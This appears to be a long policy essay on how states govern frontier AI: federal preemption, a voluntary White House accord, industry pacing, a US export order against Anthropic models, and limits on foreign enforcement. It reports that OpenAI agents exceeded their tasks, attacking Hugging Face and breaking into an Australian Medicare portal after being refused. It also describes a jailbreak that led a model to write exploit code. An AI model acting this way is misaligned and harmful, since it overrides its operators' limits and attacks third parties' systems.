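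Congress remains the larger threat to the state laws, and lately also the larger hope for stronger rules. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

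The midterm elections of November 2026 then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A Democratic bill would still need some Republican support, because the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto.

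How long the rules last depends heavily on whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. If each of the three state laws had a 90% chance of surviving each year, independently of the others, there would be a 93% chance that at least one survived five years. One surviving law might be nearly enough, because developers are likely to run the same systems in every state. But a single federal ceiling could remove all three at once. If Congress had a 10% chance of passing one each year, the chance that at least one state law survived five years would fall to about 55%. A federal floor would leave a national rule in place even if a state repealed its own.

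### The White House Accord

The federal government has also tried to get safety commitments without passing a law. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a later move away from government examination and towards what Trump called corporate self-policing.

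On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

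The companies promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently, and a board committee will receive the results. The signatories added that "over time, it may make sense" to turn these steps into law.

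If the companies keep these promises, people everywhere benefit. Controls that stop a model from breaking into computers during training protect a hospital in Nairobi as much as one in Chicago. The accord also overlaps with what the state laws require, and its promise of an outside auditor goes further than California's or New York's law. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and help decide how it is tested. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself called it "morally binding", so it adds nothing to safety coverage. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting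 optimism and self-policing.

The accord has since gained deadlines. On 3 December officials met the companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same day. These deadlines will let outsiders see whether the companies keep their promises, but missing one carries no stated penalty.

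The Biden administration also relied on voluntary commitments, which it negotiated with a similar group of companies in 2023. Federal rules on training have therefore been limited under both parties, and the 2025 change of president only partly explains their weakness.

### Companies that will slow down only together

Companies face a similar problem. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone loses customers and prevents little harm if its rivals carry on, like the state whose benefit fell from 50 to 35. California's SB 53 allows developers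 to rewrite their frameworks, so it does not stop a company from dropping such a pledge.

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

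Amodei proposed that companies give permanent, employee-like access to outside evaluators, who could confirm what the companies do. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would provide the assurance needed in the game, because a company that can see its rivals slowing down has less to fear from doing the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. He also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

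The companies can't easily do the rest alone. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support. He also called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would cover those that refuse to cooperate. But according to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

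Critics doubt that the companies should set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden small competitors more than established ones, and says Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These objections are good reasons for a government to choose the evaluators and write the standards. They don't show that a slower pace would fail to reduce risk, and a company can profit from a rule that also protects people.

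Anthropic's actions don't settle the question of motive either. A company that sincerely feared its own products but could not afford to stop alone would drop a unilateral pause and ask for a joint one, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a bill that limits its own models even when its rivals gain from the delay.

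### China's record

The Chinese government has shown that it will accept very high costs to control its technology companies. Just Security's essay describes a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that wiped trillions of dollars off their share value and split Alibaba into six entities. In the model's terms, the government judged that sB exceeded a very large c. But it was protecting its own authority, and nearly all of that benefit stayed in China.

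China's AI rules follow the same pattern. Wu writes that, besides policing content, they aim to strengthen the Communist Party's control over information and make China self-sufficient in technology. A government that counts dissent as a harm bears all of that harm at home, so s is close to 1 and the government has strong reason to keep the rules. China has accordingly added to its rules since 2023. Where costs to industry mattered more, it made concessions, such as dropping fines from its 2023 measures on generative AI.

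This record gives little evidence of how long China would keep a rule on weapons or loss of control, because the 2023 measures contain no such rule. China has no contested elections, which are one common cause of policy reversals. But its government can drop policies quickly as well as impose them, and its campaign against technology companies ended after three years.

Wu finds that American and Chinese AI rules are closely connected despite the countries' opposing ideologies, and that each country responds to what the other does. This resembles the case in the bottom row of the table on persistence, where one repeal leads to another.

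Amodei's proposal has the same difficulty. He wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, a condition that makes it acceptable in Washington but harder for China to join. He also supports limits on the export of advanced chips to China. These limits make it easier for Washington to regulate, because a rival that is further behind can take less advantage of a delay, but they look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

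### Reasons to regulate that start at home

American states have kept passing AI laws, although a reader who knew only the model and the federal record might have expected them to give up. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order against state laws, and Illinois and California passed further acts in 2026. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked him to veto it. The same group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

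The model can explain part of this. A state legislature has less reason than the president to worry about losing a race with China. New York and Illinois also host few of the companies they regulate, so much of the business cost falls on California. California is harder to explain because it has about half a percent of the world's people and is home to most of the leading American developers, yet it acted first. Its rules may burden the state so little that they were worth passing, or its legislators may care about more than the harm that would fall on their own state. If they do, the condition that sB must exceed c underestimates governments' willingness to regulate.

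Support for state laws also crosses party lines. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that preserves state authority, a position that PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes as a bipartisan agreement. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed ban on state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

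Harm at home gives the federal government its own reasons to regulate AI. The attack in July hit an American platform. The FTC has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and its chairman says he will enforce existing law strictly, even though he distrusts companies that use safety concerns to lobby for new rules. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is examining whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Its report is due around the start of February 2027. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

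Chatham House and Just Security both expect serious AI governance to come only after a crisis. The July attack was at most a small crisis, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. A disaster with many American victims would probably bring binding rules much faster, because it would be hard to deny that the danger is real and that Americans face it too. People in deployer states would then be protected late, and only if the rules also covered harm abroad.

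Voters who worry about AI's effects at home don't necessarily ask for the rules that people abroad need. The NBC poll grouped AI with data centres, which raise mostly local concerns. Fiefia wants states to keep control over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The governors proposed a similar division, with Washington handling national and international risks. This division is sensible, but it would leave the rules that people abroad depend on most to the federal government, which revoked its own executive order on AI less than 15 months after issuing it.

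## How developer states control foreign access and press foreign regulators

The US government has few binding rules on how companies train frontier models, but in June 2026 it showed that it could stop foreigners from using one of those models. Banks, hospitals and security agencies in deployer states can therefore lose a tool they rely on, and that risk gives Washington some leverage over how those states treat American companies.

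The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions, after members of the US Congress threatened to penalise SWIFT.

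A state can also continue the supply but attach conditions to it. The threat of cutting it off works best when the other side would lose a lot and has no good substitute.

A government can cut off foreign access to a frontier model unusually easily when the model runs on its developer's servers. Each request passes through the company's systems and the customer never holds a copy, so the company can end the service in minutes. To reverse a chip sale, a government has to get the chips back or wait for them to wear out, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The United States has more of this power over foreign users than China does because many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

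### Access to Mythos by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could use the model before attackers had anything similar. Within two months these roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

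The White House had a say in who else could join well before it used any legal power. In late April it opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name them, but press reports and officials have since filled in part of the list:

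- Japan's three largest banks met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo on 12 May. The Japanese government had asked the United States to grant them access, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A source quoted in CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* expected them to have the model by the end of the month.
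- In India, a single-digit number of public and private bodies gained access, according to sources who spoke to Asia Insurance Post without naming any of them.
- Samsung, SK Hynix, the securities depository Euroclear and SWIFT itself are among the companies that the Financial Times named, as The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* relates.
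- Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.
- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body in the project, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). It had to wait until September.

Three private Japanese banks wanted access to Mythos, a product of the private company Anthropic, and the Japanese government took their request to Washington. CNA's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* cites a report in the Nikkei newspaper that the banks probably learned from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that they would get access.

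People in countries with no partner still benefit from the project. When a large vendor fixes a flaw in its software, customers in Manila can install the same fix as customers in Chicago. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. The project does much less for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, unless somebody there can run the model on it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, but the project included about 200 organisations after the June expansion.

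### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that, late that evening, Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all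 users in all regions". Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive raised this with senior officials the day before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously been told of a national security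 threat.

The order may have had a second reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this concern with the company. No public evidence supports the suspicion, so it is a weak basis for judging the order.

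Anthropic obeyed but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same grounds for a recall to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

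Anthropic's later tests support its case. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If this is right, the order withheld very little from a foreign attacker, who could have quickly switched to a Chinese model. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and the Commerce Department has not published an assessment that would let outsiders check the claim.

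### A private letter as the legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

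A company can export a model's parameters, but it is less clear whether it exports anything when someone in Paris asks the model a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users never see its parameters or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough work, and the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as this kind of export.

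The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal objection may do little to help foreign users, because a developer that gets such a letter will probably comply within hours, while a court takes weeks or months.

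### Americans first, then everyone else

The US government restored access to Mythos 5 in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use the model again, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also covered the foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model, but the EU's cybersecurity agency could not.

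The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had built a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to give US officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and share its misuse reports with them before publishing them. This gives Washington a version of Farrell and Newman's other power, to learn from what passes through the hub, and means it will often know about a dangerous weakness before any foreign government does.

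Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported in late June that Brussels had to hold talks with the White House as well as the company. ENISA got access only in September, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The order explains only part of the delay, since the EU and Anthropic had also argued for months about what ENISA could do with the model. Even then, ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter said the British institute hadn't either.

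Delays like this matter because the defenders' advantage is temporary. Anthropic expected on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On the shorter estimate, an organisation that joined that day had six months to find and repair its flaws, and ENISA had less than three.

### How allied governments reacted

European politicians mostly concluded that they should depend less on American AI. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if someone else controls your infrastructure, they can unplug it. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European Commission was milder, with its spokesman saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown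 sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also said the development showed again why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

Christakis disputed that reading in *The Anthropic episode*, and thought the order might have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support Christakis on intent, since the order did not distinguish between allies and rivals, and Washington did not publicly ask any foreign government for anything in return for lifting it. But whatever its motive, the order showed what the United States can do, and deployer states have to plan for that. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts called for the order's withdrawal within a week, and leading voices called it an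 own goal that weakened collective defence.

The immediate damage was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and could do most of the same work, and open models were only months behind. The main exception was cyberdefence, where Mythos had no close substitute. American leverage over access is therefore strong for a few uses and weak for most others. It would grow if hospitals and public agencies built frontier models into their daily work, which European ones had not yet done extensively.

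Leverage also depends on whether other American companies are under similar control. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme that Trump ordered in June. If every American frontier developer complies, a foreign customer can't escape a restriction by changing supplier unless it chooses a Chinese one.

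The shock may also have made some politicians less interested in safety rules. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. A government that agrees with him may weaken its rules without any request from Washington.

### Trade threats against digital rules

The United States has so far relied mainly on tariffs to get foreign governments to change their rules. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought unfair to American companies. He went further in August 2025, in a social media post warning all countries with "Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations." He said he would raise tariffs on their exports and restrict their access to American technology and chips unless they removed measures he considered discriminatory.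 The threat to restrict access uses Farrell and Newman's mechanism to bargain for the removal of foreign regulations.

At least one government, Canada's, gave way to US pressure. It had a digital services tax, a 3% levy on what large technology companies earn from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada said it would repeal it, and the talks resumed. The timing leaves little doubt that Trump's move led to the repeal. India also dropped a 6% levy on online advertising in 2025 while negotiating with Washington, though it faced no such public ultimatum. The EU promised not to charge online services for their use of telecoms networks, but kept its main laws on digital markets and online content.

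None of these measures protected anyone from a dangerous model. There is no equally clear public case of a government repealing a safety duty on frontier developers because of American pressure. The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was at most one cause.

This record is less reassuring than it looks because few governments had a frontier safety duty to repeal. Pressure can also stop a rule from being adopted. A trade minister who saw Canada give up its tax may persuade colleagues to leave a testing requirement out of a bill without anyone outside the cabinet knowing. A tax is probably easier to give up than a safety rule, because the government can raise the money elsewhere. But a small country that expects its safety rule to have little effect on an American developer may see no reason to risk tariffs for it.

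The two developer states also compete to organise other countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to give developing countries more of a say. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries meant to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Some of those countries control chokepoints in the chip industry. Membership of either group could become a condition for good access to models or hardware. The State Department has drafted a letter concerning Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation, but the draft is weak evidence of pressure and no evidence that any government changed a rule.

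### One government can stop a model everywhere

The June order also supports the case for regulating at the source. Within hours of one letter, nobody anywhere could use Fable 5 through Anthropic or Amazon. The Philippine government could have told Filipino companies to stop using the model or tried to block it on local networks, but attackers elsewhere could have kept using it against Filipino hospitals. Only a government with authority over the developer could get the model switched off everywhere. If a future model turned out to give effective help with a biological weapon, people in deployer states would want somebody to have this power and use it quickly.

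They might even want the government to act on thin evidence, because leaving a very dangerous model available could lead to many deaths that no later correction would undo, while wrongly suspending a model for three weeks would lose its users time and money. Anthropic's objection is still serious, because a government that suspended every model with a narrow jailbreak would soon have suspended them all. Under a sensible rule, the government would weigh how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has proposed that as one of four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, along with how many tasks the technique works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how hard it is to find. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Fable jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion.

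However, the order barred only foreigners from using the two models, and the halt was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 against a bank in Manila, while the bank's own staff could not have used it to look for weaknesses. Anthropic may be able to check nationality by the time of a future order. National Law Review advised businesses to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare controls for future restrictions. Better identity checks would let Americans keep using the models under a similar order, which would then protect people in other countries less.

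The order does not count towards safety coverage either, because it created no lasting duty. Other developers did not have to test for the same weakness, and nothing obliges officials to act when the next one appears. Foreign users did gain a lasting benefit, because Anthropic's improved filter now runs for them too. But the episode may discourage the openness that a good emergency power needs. Anthropic lost its newest product over a weekend after Amazon's researchers found a weakness and the government heard about it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that AI companies could become less transparent with the government as a result.

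Deployer states had no say in when the halt began or ended, and it was hard even to know whom to ask. Six days after the order, members of Congress were still asking who in the administration could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

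## What other states can enforce against a developer abroad

If the letter that stopped Fable 5 had come from the Philippine government, Anthropic could have ignored it and, at worst, lost its customers in the Philippines.

### Making a rule, judging a case and enforcing the judgment

To control a foreign company, a state has to make a rule that covers the company, judge whether the company broke it, and enforce the judgment. International law leaves a state fairly free to make rules about products that foreigners offer on its territory, and to judge cases about them. But a state can normally seize property or detain people only within its own borders.

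Suppose the Philippines required an independent safety test for every frontier model offered to Filipinos. If a foreign developer skipped the test, a Philippine court could hear the case and fine the developer $10 million, even if the developer sent nobody to defend it.

Collecting the fine is much harder. Officials in Manila could freeze a local bank account or question a local employee, but a developer that sells through its website may have neither. Its customers pay by card and its model runs on servers abroad. Hacker and colleagues therefore distinguish prescribing a rule for a developer abroad from enforcing it. In a companion piece, *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call the handful of states that can enforce digital rules abroad "regulatory oligarchs".

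The Philippine government could ask an American court to enforce a fine or an order against a developer. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award money to a private person, if the foreign court had authority over the defendant and followed a fair procedure. But they generally refuse to collect another government's fines, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and taxes. The statute also doesn't cover an order to retrain a model, because that isn't a judgment for money. A Filipino hospital that won damages from a developer would therefore have a better chance of collecting them than the Philippine regulator would have of collecting a fine, though to win damages the hospital would have to prove that the model caused the harm.

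A state can try to bring a developer's assets within its borders. Hacker and colleagues describe localisation rules, which require a company to keep part or all of its AI supply chain in the country. Their example is a draft European certificate for cloud services whose highest level required local data storage and a headquarters in the EU, though the EU has since weakened the data requirement. Localisation gives officials assets they can seize and people they can summon. It also makes the country more expensive to serve, which matters a great deal if the market is small.

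### When a developer complies

A state that can't collect a fine from a developer may still be able to cut it off from local customers by ordering local networks to block the service or forbidding local businesses to pay for it. The developer complies if the revenue it would lose, minus what it would save by no longer serving those customers, is greater than the cost of complying with the rule. Otherwise it does better to leave the market or ignore the rule.

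Suppose the Philippines requires a safety test that would cost a developer $50 million, and the developer earns $20 million there. It would lose $30 million by complying, so it doesn't. Now suppose five countries, each worth $20 million to the developer, adopt a common rule and accept the same test. The test still costs $50 million, but $100 million of revenue now depends on it, so the developer complies and keeps $50 million.

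The five countries gain this strength only if one test satisfies all of them. If each demanded its own $50 million test, the developer would refuse each one, just as it would refuse a single country acting alone. Two countries could defect, because the remaining three would still put enough at stake ($60 million), but a third defection would leave too little. This arithmetic is the main reason proposals for deployer states so often involve coalitions and shared standards.

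So far the example assumes that a developer that breaks the rule is certain to lose the market. In practice, officials may not notice the violation or may be unwilling to block a popular service. The table shows what the developer keeps, in millions of dollars, if it ignores the rule and has a 25% or 75% chance of losing the market.

| Market | Comply | Leave | Ignore, 25% chance of losing the market | Ignore, 75% chance |
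|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | −30 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Five countries, one rule | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |

With one country, the developer does best to ignore the rule in both cases. It would have reason to leave only if staying would put something else at risk, such as local staff, property or its reputation. With five countries, it complies only if the chance of losing the market is greater than one in two. The full condition is that C is less than R multiplied by that chance. Regulators who can detect violations therefore increase a state's leverage in the same way as extra customers.

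The cost of complying depends on the rule. A new training run might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while an email about a security incident costs almost nothing. It is also cheap for a developer to repeat abroad what it already has to do at home. A country with a $20 million market could probably get copies of the safety documents that a developer prepares for California, even if that market could never justify the cost of a separate test for that country. But California and the developer would still decide what the documents contain.

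### What twenty jurisdictions have written into law

A working paper by Schwab and colleagues, dated August 2026, provides the best evidence of how many deployer states have tried to bind developers. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, Germany, Britain, Kenya, Peru and Nigeria. The team selected them partly for regional spread and for the languages it could read.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They kept 101 documents, including laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, that either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or deal with risks specific to it. They split these documents into provisions and coded each provision for its legal force, who has to do what, and what happens if they don't. The provisions fall into four areas: assessing large-scale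 risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding.

Of the 382 provisions found, 85, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the 85 and Brazil has 18. Britain has 12, all in two acts on online safety and crime, and none of the 12 binds the developer of a general-purpose model.

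Evaluation matters most here, because it is how a government finds out what a model can do before people use it. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act, and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI. Article 30 seems to contradict the paper's abstract, which states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The safest reading is that only the EU and perhaps South Korea impose one. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would do so, but none had passed by the end of July.

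South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding, economy-wide duty on developers to assess large-scale risks. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires them to report serious incidents. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid an ability. More than half of the 127 don't specify who should detect a breach. A ban on a use applies to whoever uses the model, who is usually easier to find than the developer.

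The study's sample is not random, so the 22% can't be generalised to the whole world, and states with fewer resources than these twenty probably have less binding law. The count gives minor and major duties equal weight because the researchers made one record per section of each document. They borrowed much of their framework from the AI Act, so comparisons favour the EU. For texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, they relied on AI-assisted translation, with back-translation and expert checks. They also left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be secret.

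The researchers coded what documents require, not what companies do, so the 22% understates how much pressure governments can apply. An expert in Japan told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. But these examples involve banks and suppliers within the government's reach, so the study probably does not understate by much what states can demand of a developer in San Francisco.

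### The Medicare breach

Australia has 45 provisions in the mapping, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Its binding provisions cover particular sectors, and its incident reporting provisions are guidance. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, no Australian rule required OpenAI to tell the government.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

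The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
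|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

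OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing old test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It then waited about four weeks before emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, when OpenAI already had its internal record of the breach.

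The direct harm was small, and ministers called the breach minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But the flaw stayed open for 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about ten hours, down from two and a half years in the past.

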